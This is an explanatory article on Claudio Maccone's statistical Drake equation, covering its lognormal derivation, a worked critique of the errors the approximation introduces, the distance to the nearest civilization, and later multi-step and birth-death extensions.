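# The statistical Drake equation: Claudio Maccone's lognormal estimate of the number of alien civilizations

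## The Drake equation and its single-number answers, 1961 to 2007

The statistical Drake equation estimates how many civilizations in the Milky Way can now communicate over interstellar distances. The Italian scientist Claudio Maccone presented it in 2008 as a revision of the Drake equation, a product of seven numbers that the American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961. Maccone replaced Drake's fixed value for each number with a range of values and their probabilities, so the answer is also a range. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, multiplied the same kind of factors with far wider ranges and found a large chance that humanity is alone.

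Drake's equation dates from the first years of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Bertolami (2025) recounts this history in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued that radio telescopes could already pick up broadcasts from planets of other stars. Drake tried this in the spring of 1960, pointing a 26-meter dish in Green Bank, West Virginia, at two nearby Sun-like stars for six hours a day, but he detected nothing. Green Bank hosted the first SETI conference the next year. Drake needed an agenda, so he listed what one would have to know to judge the chances of success. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Search for Technosignatures* that the equation originated as a way to structure a meeting.

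### Two forms of the equation

Drake's form is

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

where N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy now able to communicate over interstellar distances, and the Drake factors are:

- R∗, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year
- fp, the fraction of stars that have planets
- ne, the number of planets suitable for life in each system that has planets
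- fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises
- fi, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves
- fc, the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a detectable technology develops
- L, the average number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable

The factors before L multiply to give the number of new civilizations per year. Multiplying that rate by L, the average lifetime, gives N, the number of civilizations that exist at any moment, just as a town with 100 births a year and a life expectancy of 80 settles at 8,000 people. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) considers the most optimistic case, in which one star forms each year and every other factor before L equals one, so N equals L. If civilizations last 1,000 years, the Galaxy holds about 1,000 of them, only one star in a hundred million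 has one, and the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away.

The astronomer Carl Sagan used a slightly different form in his book *Cosmos*, and Maccone took it over:

N = Ns × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

Ns is the number of stars in the Galaxy, and fL (with a capital L, unlike the fl for life) is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization. The five factors in the middle are the same. If stars form at a steady rate and a planet lasts T years, then Ns is R∗ × T and fL is L/T, so T cancels and the two forms agree. Real galaxies do not form stars so steadily, so the forms can differ by a modest factor, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

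### What astronomers have measured

In 1961 Drake had a rough value for only one factor, the rate of star formation, according to National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*. That rate is now fairly well known. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) extrapolates from hot, massive stars near the Sun and gives 0.67 times the Sun's mass per year. *Gravitational Binding and Star Formation in Molecular Clouds of the Milky Way* (2025) gives 1.5, and *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (Neilson, 2026) gives about 2. An average new star has about half the Sun's mass, so these figures mean between one and four stars a year. Vidal and colleagues repeat an older and wider range, 2 to 16, which still spans less than a factor of ten.

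Planets outside the Solar System were once conjecture, but astronomers have now found more than 6,000. Nesvorný, Yahalomi and colleagues (2026), in *ExoMOD I. A Forward Model for the Orbital Architecture*, use data from NASA's Kepler telescope to calculate that a Sun-like star has on average about 2.4 planets between half and seven times Earth's radius with orbits of 3 to 300 days. Most estimates of fp are therefore close to one. Neilson's figure of 20% is hard to reconcile with this average, because stars with planets would then need to have about 12 such planets each on average.

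The evidence for ne is thinner. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to count Earth-size planets in the habitable zone, the range of orbits where a planet like Earth could keep liquid water on its surface. The Kepler team's final result was 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per Sun-like star with strict limits to the zone, and 0.58 to 0.88 with generous ones. Other groups get different results, partly because they use different definitions. In one analysis, lowering the smallest "Earth-size" radius from 0.75 to 0.5 of Earth's more than doubled the estimate. Kepler also found very few planets of this kind, and it could not detect any with orbits longer than 710 days because a planet had to pass in front of its star three times to register. Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from larger and closer planets. Even a planet of the right size in the right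 orbit may lack water or air.

In the 65 years since Drake wrote the equation, astronomers have measured the factors up to ne, but the later ones are about as uncertain as they were in 1961. Astronomers know of one planet with life, and Neilson concludes that fl is greater than zero "but nothing more". In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) class fl, fi, fc and L as highly uncertain, with ranges that can span tens of orders of magnitude.

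### Sagan's two galaxies

Sagan's calculation in *Cosmos* shows how much room this leaves. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010), a primer on Maccone's method from a US military agency, reprints it in full. Sagan chose a value for each factor and multiplied as he went:

| Factor | Sagan's value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Ns | 400 billion | 400 billion stars |
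| fp | 1/3 | about 130 billion planetary systems |
| ne | 2 | about 300 billion suitable planets |
| fl | 1/3 | about 100 billion planets with life |
| fi × fc | 1/100 | about 1 billion planets that have had a technical civilization |

Only fL remained to be estimated. Earth has had radio astronomy for a few decades out of some billions of years, so its own fL so far is less than one in a hundred million. If this is typical, because civilizations destroy themselves soon after they learn to build radio telescopes, N is about 10. If instead one civilization in a hundred survives this stage and lasts about as long as its planet, the average fL is about 1/100 and N is about 10 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of a million even though they assume the same stars, planets and biology.

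Sagan concluded that the main uncertainty lay in politics, economics and human nature. That conclusion depends on his value of 1/3 for fl, which he chose because the building blocks of life form easily in experiments. No observation excludes an fl of one in a billion. With that value, about 270 planets would have had life, and fewer than three would ever have had a technical civilization. N would be about 0.03, even with the generous fL of 1/100.

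In several of the papers, N is the expected number of civilizations, meaning the average over many galaxies with the same Drake factors, so it can be a fraction such as 0.03. Sandberg and colleagues give the chance that such a galaxy has no civilizations as about e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. That chance is about 97% when N is 0.03 and 37% when N is 1.

### Point estimates and the Fermi paradox

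The guests at Green Bank in 1961 used ranges for some factors but set both fl and fi to one. Their lowest guesses multiplied to 20 civilizations and their highest to 50 million. Most of the gap came from L, which they put between 1,000 and 100 million years.

Most later authors gave a single value for N. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of these estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude. Optimists tend to get answers near N = L, and pessimists near N = 1.

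Each of these answers is a point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity with no range. An author may write that fl is only a best guess, but the product of the seven factors does not show whether they were carefully measured or guessed. The errors also compound. If four of the factors could each be ten times too high or too low, N could be ten thousand times too high or too low. Maccone objected that the equation came without error bars, and he set out to add them.

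The missing range matters most when someone compares N with what astronomers see. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. Crawford credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox behind the question in 1975. Planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, against Earth's 4.5 billion, so if technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, most civilizations should have a head start on us of about 2.5 billion years. Yet no one has seen any sign of another civilization, a fact that Sandberg and colleagues call the Fermi observation.

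Failing to detect radio signals is weak evidence against alien civilizations, since most of Crawford's thousand civilizations would be too far away to hear. The possibility of interstellar travel makes the silence harder to explain. In Crawford's optimistic case, one civilization arises every year, which adds up to ten billion over the Galaxy's history, and any of them might have come here. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed.

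Of the published values that Sandberg and colleagues collected, 64% are above 100. With N at exactly 100, the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. Anyone who treats such a high estimate as certain has to rule out an empty galaxy and explain why the other civilizations are invisible, perhaps because they hide or destroy themselves. The explanation has to apply to almost all of them, because a disaster that removed 99% of a million civilizations would leave ten thousand. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from this false certainty and disappears without it.

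### Describing an uncertain number

Replacing a point estimate with a range requires the idea of a random variable, a quantity that has a probability for each of its possible values instead of one fixed value, such as the roll of a die. The fraction fl has only one true value, but since nobody knows it, fl can also be treated as a random variable. Its probabilities then express credence, or how likely a person should think each value is, given what they know.

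Several numbers summarize a random variable. The mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The median has half the probability below it and half above. The mode is the most probable value, where the probability curve peaks. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures spread. The mean and median can be very far apart, as in Sagan's optimistic scenario, where 99 civilizations in 100 die young. The median civilization there lasts for perhaps a hundred-millionth of its planet's life, but the one that survives raises the mean to 1/100.

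The shape of the distribution also matters. In a uniform distribution, every value between two limits is equally likely, while in a log-uniform distribution, every order of magnitude is equally likely. If a factor is known only to lie between 0.001 and 1, using a uniform distribution means assuming that it is probably large, with a mean of 0.5 and less than a 1% chance of being below 0.01. A log-uniform distribution gives a one-in-three chance of being below 0.01, a mean of 0.14 and a median of 0.03.

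A lognormal distribution describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It has a single peak and a long tail toward high values, which pulls the mean above the median. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is one order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median, and if it is two orders of magnitude, the mean is about 40,000 times the median.

Multiplying uncertain factors produces this kind of lopsidedness even when the factors themselves are simple. Imagine 1,000 suitable planets and three unknown fractions, each equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The fractions can combine in 27 equally likely ways:

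| N | Ways out of 27 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1 |

The median and mode of N are both 1. The mean is about 51, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the one case where all three fractions equal one. N exceeds its mean in only 4 of the 27 cases and falls below 1 in 10 of them. The standard deviation is about 189, so the usual range of "mean plus or minus one standard deviation" would run from −138 to 240 civilizations. Even if two authors agreed completely about what they did and did not know, one would report N = 1 by putting the middle value of each fraction into the Drake equation, and the other would report N = 51 by using the mean of each.

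## Maccone's lognormal distribution for the number of civilizations, 2007 to 2010

Maccone spent about ten years looking for the distribution of N when every Drake factor is a random variable, and found an approximate answer in September 2007. Drake heard an early version at the SETI Institute in April 2008, where Maccone apologized to him for "disrupting the beautiful simplicity" of his equation. Maccone presented the answer at the International Astronautical Congress in Glasgow on October 1, 2008. The paper came out in *Acta Astronautica* in 2010, as Maccone recounts in a later article, *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer of March 2010 reprints the full 2008 text as an appendix. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, credit Maccone with the first statistical Drake equation.

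### From a product to a lognormal distribution

Sums of random variables are much easier to handle than products, so Maccone began by taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the equation:

ln N = ln Ns + ln fp + ln ne + ln fl + ln fi + ln fc + ln fL

Each term on the right is a random variable with a mean and a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The mean of ln N is the sum of the seven means. If the factors are independent, so that knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the variance of ln N is the sum of the seven variances. Maccone called these sums μ and σ².

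He then applied the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities approaches a bell curve if none of them dominates. ln N therefore approximately follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each factor can have almost any distribution, because the result depends only on the means and variances of the factors' logarithms.

The last step is to undo the logarithm. If ln N follows a bell curve, N is lognormal, and its probability density is

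f(n) = 1 / (nσ√(2π)) × e^(−(ln n − μ)² / (2σ²))

for n above zero. The area under this curve between two values of n is the probability that N lies between them. The n in the denominator comes from the change of scale, since one extra civilization makes a large difference to ln n when n is small and hardly any when n is large. The usual summary numbers follow from μ and σ:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
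- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)
- standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1)

To get actual numbers, Maccone assumed that each factor is uniform between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. Averaging ln x, and then its squared distance from that average, over this range gives

- mean of the logarithm = [b(ln b − 1) − a(ln a − 1)] / (b − a)
- variance of the logarithm = 1 − ab(ln b − ln a)² / (b − a)²

μ is the sum of the seven means, and σ² is the sum of the seven variances. The full distribution for N can therefore be calculated from seven ranges with a pocket calculator.

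### Why uniform distributions?

In the 2008 paper Maccone chose uniform distributions because they kept the calculation simple. The 2010 primer adds a justification from information theory, the field that the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon measured the uncertainty in a distribution p(x) by its entropy, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, which is greatest when the probability is most evenly spread. Suppose that a and b are all anyone knows about a factor. Maximizing the entropy, while keeping the total probability at one, leads to the condition

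−ln p(x) − 1 + λ = 0

where λ is a constant. So p(x) must be the same everywhere between a and b, which makes it the uniform distribution, with p(x) = 1/(b − a). Maccone considered this the safest choice for someone who does not know the true shape.

The argument for a uniform distribution depends on a known range, and that range largely determines the result. In Maccone's scheme, scientists supply a mean and a standard deviation for each factor, which set the lower limit a at the mean minus √3 standard deviations and the upper limit b at the mean plus √3 standard deviations. An expert who puts fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has therefore ruled out any value below 0.327, whatever the shape of the distribution within the range. The argument also fits the scheme badly because, when the mean and standard deviation are what is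 known, a bell curve (cut off at zero if the quantity has to be positive) has the greatest entropy, not a uniform distribution.

The theorem doesn't determine whether a factor with an agreed range should have a uniform or a log-uniform distribution, because maximizing the entropy of ln x instead of x gives the log-uniform one. In Maccone's numerical example, fi and fc both range from 0.027 to 0.373, and making just these two factors log-uniform would cut the mean of N from 3,500 to about 1,500.

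Kipping and Lewis (*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, 2024) favor a third way to express ignorance, from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Jaynes imagined a row of beakers of water and an unknown compound. Before any test, one should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in almost none, because a result near half would require finely balanced conditions. Kipping and Lewis apply the same reasoning to life on Earth-like planets and get a U-shaped curve, with most of the probability near 0 and 1. Maccone's range for fl, from 0.327 to 0.673, covers only the middle of this curve, where the probability is lowest.

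### A worked example

Maccone illustrated the method with these inputs. The last two columns show the results of his formulas for each range, and their totals are μ and σ². The entries are rounded.

| Factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Mean of logarithm | Variance of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ns | 350 billion | 1 billion | 348.3 to 351.7 billion | 26.581 | 0.00001 |
| fp | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.327 to 0.673 | −0.714 | 0.042 |
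| ne | 1 | 0.577 | 0 to 2 | −0.307 | 1.000 |
| fl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.327 to 0.673 | −0.714 | 0.042 |
| fi | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.027 to 0.373 | −1.782 | 0.422 |
| fc | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.027 to 0.373 | −1.782 | 0.422 |
| fL | 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.83 to 1.17 in a million | −13.821 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | | 7.462 | 1.939 |

He did not offer these numbers as serious estimates, writing that "we just care about its mathematics." The upper limit of 2 for ne allows for Mars as a second Earth-type planet in the Solar System. The value of fL assumes that civilizations last 10,000 years on average out of 10 billion, and its range only allows averages between about 8,300 and 11,700 years, a far narrower range than the guests at Green Bank had allowed. Even the range for the number of stars leaves out Sagan's figure of 400 billion.

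Multiplying the seven means gives a point estimate of 3,500 civilizations. With μ = 7.462 and σ = 1.392, the lognormal distribution has a mode of 250, a median of 1,740, a mean of 4,590 and a standard deviation of 11,195. Maccone treated the mean as the most important of these figures. He called the result good news for SETI because a proper statistical treatment seemed to raise the expected number of civilizations by almost a third, from 3,500 to 4,590. He also found the large standard deviation encouraging, since one standard deviation above the mean is 15,785.

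### The missing 1,090 civilizations

Maccone first computed the distribution of N from the same inputs without the central limit theorem. He took the Fourier transform of the distribution of each input's logarithm, multiplied the seven transforms, and inverted the product numerically. This gave a mean of 3,500 and a standard deviation of 3,953. He took the mean's match with the point estimate as proof that his mathematics was correct.

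Maccone's mean of 4,590 for N, the number of civilizations, is wrong. It should be 3,500, because he used the old fixed values as the means of his factors, and the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, however wide their ranges are. Maccone himself had written in *The Statistical Drake Equation*, his abstract for the Glasgow congress, that the mean of the lognormal is the N of the ordinary Drake equation. The extra 1,090 civilizations come from approximating the distribution of N as a lognormal.

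The exact standard deviation can also be calculated without Fourier transforms. For each factor, dividing the standard deviation by the mean, squaring the result and adding one gives 1.04 for fp and fl, 1.333 for ne, 1.25 for fi and fc, 1.01 for fL and almost exactly 1 for Ns. The product of all seven is 2.276. Subtracting one and taking the square root gives about 1.13, and multiplying that by the mean of 3,500 gives Maccone's 3,953. The lognormal value of 11,195 is nearly three times the exact one.

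The approximation goes wrong here because it matches the mean and variance of ln N, while the mean of N depends heavily on rare, very large values, as in the earlier example of three unknown fractions. The central limit theorem justifies the bell curve for the central part of a sum's distribution, as *Theory of Financial Risk* explains, but for a fixed number of terms the fit can fail far from the center, where these rare values lie.

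Maccone's inputs limit N to about 52,000, its value when every factor is at the top of its range. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, and this one gives a 0.7% chance to values above 52,000. These impossible values account for about 15% of its mean, or 680 civilizations, which is more than half of the excess. Most of the rest comes from values in the tens of thousands, which are possible but much less likely under Maccone's inputs than under the lognormal.

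Maccone plotted the lognormal and the numerically calculated curve for up to 4,000 civilizations. He judged them "virtually coincident" above 1,500 and decided to "discard forever" the numerical calculations. But the plot leaves out values above 4,000, which contribute nearly four-fifths of the lognormal's mean.

The error also grows as the inputs become more uncertain. Suppose an expert knows nothing about the origin of life and lets fl range from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.327 to 0.673. The mean of fl is still 0.5, so the true mean of N is still 3,500. But the variance of ln fl rises from 0.042 to 1, which raises the mean of the lognormal to nearly 5,600.

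### The chance that N is below one

At the other end of the curve, the lognormal makes small values of N far too unlikely. (Kipping and Lewis point out that Maccone's distribution describes beliefs about the expected number of civilizations, so N can be a fraction.)

Maccone did not calculate the chance that N is below 1, but it follows from his inputs in a few steps. Write N as M × ne, where M is the product of the other six factors. N is below 1 when ne is below 1/M. Since ne is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of this is 1/(2M) for any given M. (M is never less than 22, so 1/M always falls inside the range of ne.)

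What remains is to average 1/(2M) over the possible values of M. Because the factors are independent, the average of 1/M is the product of the averages of their reciprocals, and for a factor that is uniform between a and b the average reciprocal is ln(b/a) / (b − a). This comes to 2.086 for fp and fl, 7.603 for fi and fc, 1.010 million for fL, and one in 350 billion for Ns. Therefore

chance that N < 1 = ½ × 2.086² × 7.603² × 1,010,000 / 350,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00036

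or about 1 in 2,750. For the lognormal, N = 1 means ln N = 0, which is 7.462/1.392 = 5.36 standard deviations below the mean of ln N. The chance that a bell curve gives a value that low is about 4 in 100 million, so the approximation understates the probability by a factor of nearly 9,000.

The mode of 250 is also a product of the approximation. For any given M, N is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2M, and the density of a mixture of such distributions never rises as N increases. The true density is flat from 0 to 44 and falls after that.

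The same method, with numerical averaging over M for the larger values, gives the rest of the distribution:

| Chance that N is below | From Maccone's inputs | From the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036% | 0.000004% |
| 10 | 0.36% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 76% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 52,100 | 100% | 99.3% |

With inputs this narrow, an empty galaxy is very unlikely either way. The low end becomes important with the much wider ranges that Sandberg and colleagues used in 2018.

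### Seven factors and the central limit theorem

*Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) sets out the simplest version of the theorem for products, which requires all the factors to have the same distribution. The Drake factors do not, so Maccone relied on more general forms by the mathematicians Aleksandr Lyapunov and Jarl Lindeberg. *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions* (2013) describes Lyapunov's form as one of the most general. Lyapunov's form lets each term have its own distribution if the terms' variances and third moments meet a condition that in effect prevents a few terms from dominating the sum. Maccone wrote that the Drake equation certainly meets such conditions because of the "reality" of the astronomy, biology and sociology in it, but he did not elaborate.

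These conditions apply as the number of terms grows without limit, but the Drake equation has only seven. In Maccone's example, the seven also contribute very unequally to the variance of ln N. The number of suitable planets, ne, contributes 1.000 of the total 1.939, or 52%. Together, ne, fi and fc contribute 95%, so ln N behaves more like a sum of three terms than of seven.

The shape of ln ne adds to the problem. Because ne can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never more than 2, its logarithm has a sharp upper edge and a long tail toward low values. Adding the other six terms reduces this skew without removing it, so the sum doesn't quite match a symmetrical bell curve. The lognormal therefore gives too much probability to very large N and too little to very small N. Maccone proposed adding more factors to the equation, which would slowly improve the fit if they were independent and of similar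 weight. For uniform factors that all have the same range, Dettmann and Georgiou (2009), in *Product of n independent uniform random variables*, note that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of factors, so halving the error could take four times as many factors.

An exact formula for the product of a finite number of uniform random variables already existed, but Maccone believed that none was possible and so accepted the approximation. Springer and Thompson had developed general methods for such problems in *The Distribution of Products of Independent Random Variables* (1966). Dettmann and Georgiou cite a 2002 paper in Japanese by T. Ishihara that gives the density for uniform factors with different ranges, which is Maccone's case. The exact formula has a different expression on each stretch of the curve, however, and is much clumsier than a lognormal.

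The lognormal is a reasonable substitute for the exact distribution in the middle of its range. Between 1,000 and 20,000 civilizations, its cumulative probabilities are within about five percentage points of the exact ones, and its median is 1,740, against a true median of about 2,100. Maccone also achieved his aim of giving the Drake equation error bars, and his sum for σ² shows how much each factor contributes to them. With his inputs, knowing the exact number of stars in the Galaxy would barely change the uncertainty in N, while knowing ne exactly would halve the variance of ln N.

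## The distance to the nearest civilization and changes to the model, 2008 to 2024

Maccone also used his distribution for N to estimate the distance to the nearest civilization. A search can succeed only if a civilization is transmitting within range, and the largest radio telescopes have a range of a few hundred light years, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's primer. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

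### From a number to a distance

Maccone treated the Galaxy as a flat cylinder with radius R and thickness h, and divided its volume equally among N civilizations, including ours. He pictured each share as a sphere with a civilization at its center. The distance D between two neighbors is then twice the radius of a sphere, so

πR²h / N = (4/3)π(D/2)³

Solving for D gives

D = C / ∛N, where C = ∛(6R²h)

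Maccone's value for C is 28,845 light years. A thousand civilizations would therefore be 2,885 light years apart, and a million would be 288 light years apart. His text gives R as 50,000 light years and the thickness h as 16,000 light years, but these figures would make C 62,145 light years. Setting h to 1,600 light years gives 28,845, so the 16,000 is probably a misprint.

Since N is a random variable, D is one too. Taking logarithms gives ln D = ln C − (ln N)/3. If ln N follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then ln D follows a bell curve with mean ln C − μ/3 and standard deviation σ/3. The density of D is

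f(r) = 3 / (rσ√(2π)) × e^(−(ln(C³/r³) − μ)² / (2σ²))

This density is another lognormal, with a third of the original spread, but Maccone thought it was new. At a meeting in Arizona in February 2008, the physicist Paul Davies suggested calling it the "Maccone distribution."

With the inputs from Maccone's worked example, the distance to the nearest civilization has a mode of 1,933 light years, a median of about 2,400, a mean of 2,670 and a standard deviation of 1,309. It has a 75% chance of lying within one standard deviation of the mean, between 1,361 and 3,979 light years. Maccone called the lower end of that range good news for SETI, though it is still several times the range of the telescopes in the primer.

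The cube root makes D much less sensitive than N to mistakes. If N is wrong by a factor of a thousand, D is wrong by a factor of ten. The lognormal approximation, which made the mean of N 31% too high, therefore does little harm to the mean of D. The exact mean follows from the average of x^(−1/3) for each factor, which for a factor that is uniform between a and b is

3(b^(2/3) − a^(2/3)) / (2(b − a))

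Multiplying the seven averages and then C gives 2,723 light years, 2% above Maccone's figure. But the exact standard deviation is about 1,935 light years, compared with Maccone's 1,309. The lognormal underestimates the probability of small values of N, which produce long distances. A distance above 10,000 light years requires N to be below 24, which has a probability of 0.9% with Maccone's inputs but 0.1% with the lognormal.

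### Random positions in a thin disk

Maccone called equal spacing a "crazy assumption" but kept it as the best guess available. Random positions are more natural for civilizations that arise independently, and they put the nearest one much closer. In Maccone's picture a sphere of radius D/2 contains one civilization on average, so a sphere of radius r around Earth contains (2r/D)³ others on average. If their positions are random, the chance that it contains none is

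e^(−(2r/D)³)

The average distance to the nearest civilization is then about 0.45 × D. The chance that the nearest one is farther than D is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

Both calculations assume that the spheres fit inside the Galaxy. The disk is only 1,600 light years thick, and D is larger than that whenever N is below about 5,900, which has a probability of about 80% under Maccone's lognormal. Civilizations that far apart are spread roughly in two dimensions, and the average distance from Earth to the nearest one is about 44,300/√N light years. Because this distance varies with the inverse square root of N, it is more sensitive to errors in N than Maccone's law suggests.

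For 3,500 civilizations, Maccone's law gives a distance of 1,900 light years to the nearest one. Placing the civilizations at random in a disk of the right thickness, with Earth in the middle, gives an average distance of about 880 light years. It also gives a 14% chance that the nearest civilization is within 500 light years, a range where Maccone found the probability to be practically zero. His distribution includes uncertainty about N, the number of civilizations, but leaves out random variation in their positions.

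The law has no meaning at N = 1, because N includes humanity and there is no neighbor to measure to. It still gives a value there, C = 28,845 light years, which is the diameter of a sphere with the same volume as the disk. This is roughly the distance to the center of the Galaxy, but only by coincidence. Maccone noticed the match and took it as a hint to search there first.

### From seven factors to fifty

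Maccone ended his 2008 paper with what he called the Data Enrichment Principle, "The Higher the Number of Factors in the Statistical Drake equation, The Better." Drake's list has no factor for asteroid impacts, for example, because scientists did not link an impact to the extinction of the dinosaurs until 1980. Maccone imagined that the equation might one day grow into a huge computer program, an "Encyclopaedia Galactica."

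Mieli, Valli and Maccone (2023), in *Astrobiology*, applied the principle by expanding the equation to 49 levels, or 50 steps by the count in the title. They divided most of the steps into two kinds. In a "phase", such as finding the way out of a maze, the chance of success grows with time. If the chance of success in one period is p, the chance in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a "challenge", such as crossing a rope bridge, more time means more danger. If the chance of surviving one period is p, the chance of surviving n periods is p^n.

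They estimated a range for each step and combined the steps into nine larger factors, which Mieli, Valli and Maccone list in *La Galassia vivente*, a set of slides on the paper:

| Factor | Steps | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stars of suitable types in the disk | 1 | 10 to 12 billion |
| Suitable planets per star | 1 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Fraction that stay habitable long enough | 9 | 0.037 to 0.11 |
| Fraction on which life arises | 10 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
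| Fraction of those that develop complex cells | 8 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Fraction of those that develop animals | 4 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Fraction of those that develop a technological civilization | 9 | 0.013 to 0.057 |
| Fraction of civilizations that choose to communicate | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lifetime of a civilization as a fraction of 7 billion years | 7 | 6.3 to 8.3 in a million |

The last range corresponds to an average lifetime of about 50,000 years and applies to "static" civilizations, which stay in their own planetary systems. Mieli and colleagues also considered "dynamic" civilizations, which command about 10^20 watts, ten million times humanity's power, and can travel between stars. They gave a civilization a 0.1% to 0.83% chance of surviving the 400,000 years needed to reach this stage, and assumed that it would then never die out.

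In the poster *The Living Galaxy*, Mieli, Valli and Maccone estimate that N is 3.41 for static civilizations (standard deviation 2.43) and 2,214 for dynamic ones (standard deviation 2,224). They also estimate that nearly half a million static civilizations have already died out. In the slides, the average distance to a neighbor is about 18,700 light years for static civilizations and 2,160 for dynamic ones. But dynamic civilizations can move, and the poster suggests that they are probably within about 50 light years of Earth. Mieli and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the Fermi paradox in another form.

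The figure of 2,214 depends heavily on the assumption of immortality, because every dynamic civilization that has ever arisen still counts toward N. It also depends on steps that nobody has observed. The paper's account of the origin of life follows a theory by the Italian physicist Mario Ageno, parts of which still lack experimental support. One of the ten phases is the emergence of the genetic code, which the slides give a 1% to 2% chance in every five years, with 20 years available before conditions change. All ten phases together have a 0.73% chance of success in about a million years. Over 100 million years, or roughly 100 attempts, the chance rises to 52%.

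If the genetic code were a thousand times less likely to emerge in each five-year period, the chance of life would fall from 52% to about 0.07%, and the number of dynamic civilizations would fall from 2,214 to about three. The range in the table, 0.32 to 0.66, does not account for this possibility.

### More factors and shared causes

Maccone (2024), in *Mathematical Astrobiology*, repeats that the results become "more and more reliable" as the number of inputs grows. But under the central limit theorem, adding inputs improves only the fit to a lognormal, not the accuracy of the inputs' ranges.

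Splitting a factor helps when there is data on its parts. To estimate the danger from exploding stars, for instance, Mieli and colleagues started from a rate of three supernovae per century in the Galaxy. That gives about 200 million over 7 billion years, or one for every thousand stars. A typical star would then be about 50 light years from the nearest supernova. They concluded that a planet has a 60% to 80% chance of avoiding a supernova within 40 light years. This estimate is rough, but astronomers can check and improve it. For the planet's magnetic field, they had little evidence and chose 40% to 60%.

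Splitting a factor into guessed parts can make the answer look more certain than it is. Suppose each of ten steps has a range whose upper limit is twice its lower limit. The logarithm of each step then has a variance of 0.039. If the steps are independent, the variances add up to 0.39, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of only 1.9 in the product, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. But if a shared cause makes all ten guesses too high or too low together, the standard deviations add instead, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 7.2.

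The biological steps probably share causes. Mieli and colleagues say that the astronomical dangers are largely independent of one another but that the biological steps are not. They suspect that oxygen was the deciding factor for both complex cells and animals, since each appeared after a large rise in oxygen on Earth. If oxygen usually builds up more slowly on other planets, several of the ranges are too high for the same reason.

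Multiplying the fractions is correct if their values are known, even though the steps have to happen in order, because each fraction already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Maccone's formula for σ², however, requires the estimates of the fractions to be independent.

The paper also benefits less from the theorem than its 50 steps suggest, because the final calculation multiplies only nine factors. Mieli and colleagues applied the lognormal to each group of steps and used the mean plus or minus √3 standard deviations as the range for a new factor. The standard deviation for static civilizations is 71% of the mean, compared with an exact 113% in Maccone's 2008 example, even though no one had learned in the meantime how often life begins.

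### Two factors instead of fifty

Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, went in the opposite direction and combined every factor before L into a single birth rate:

N = birth rate × average lifetime

Kipping and Lewis point out that this form avoids arguments about which steps belong in the equation. A list based on Earth's history might leave out other routes to intelligence, such as life on a moon of a planet that has no star. The birth rate includes every route, known or unknown. But it doesn't guide researchers on what to study, as Drake's equation was meant to in 1961, and it is as poorly known as the product of the factors it replaces.

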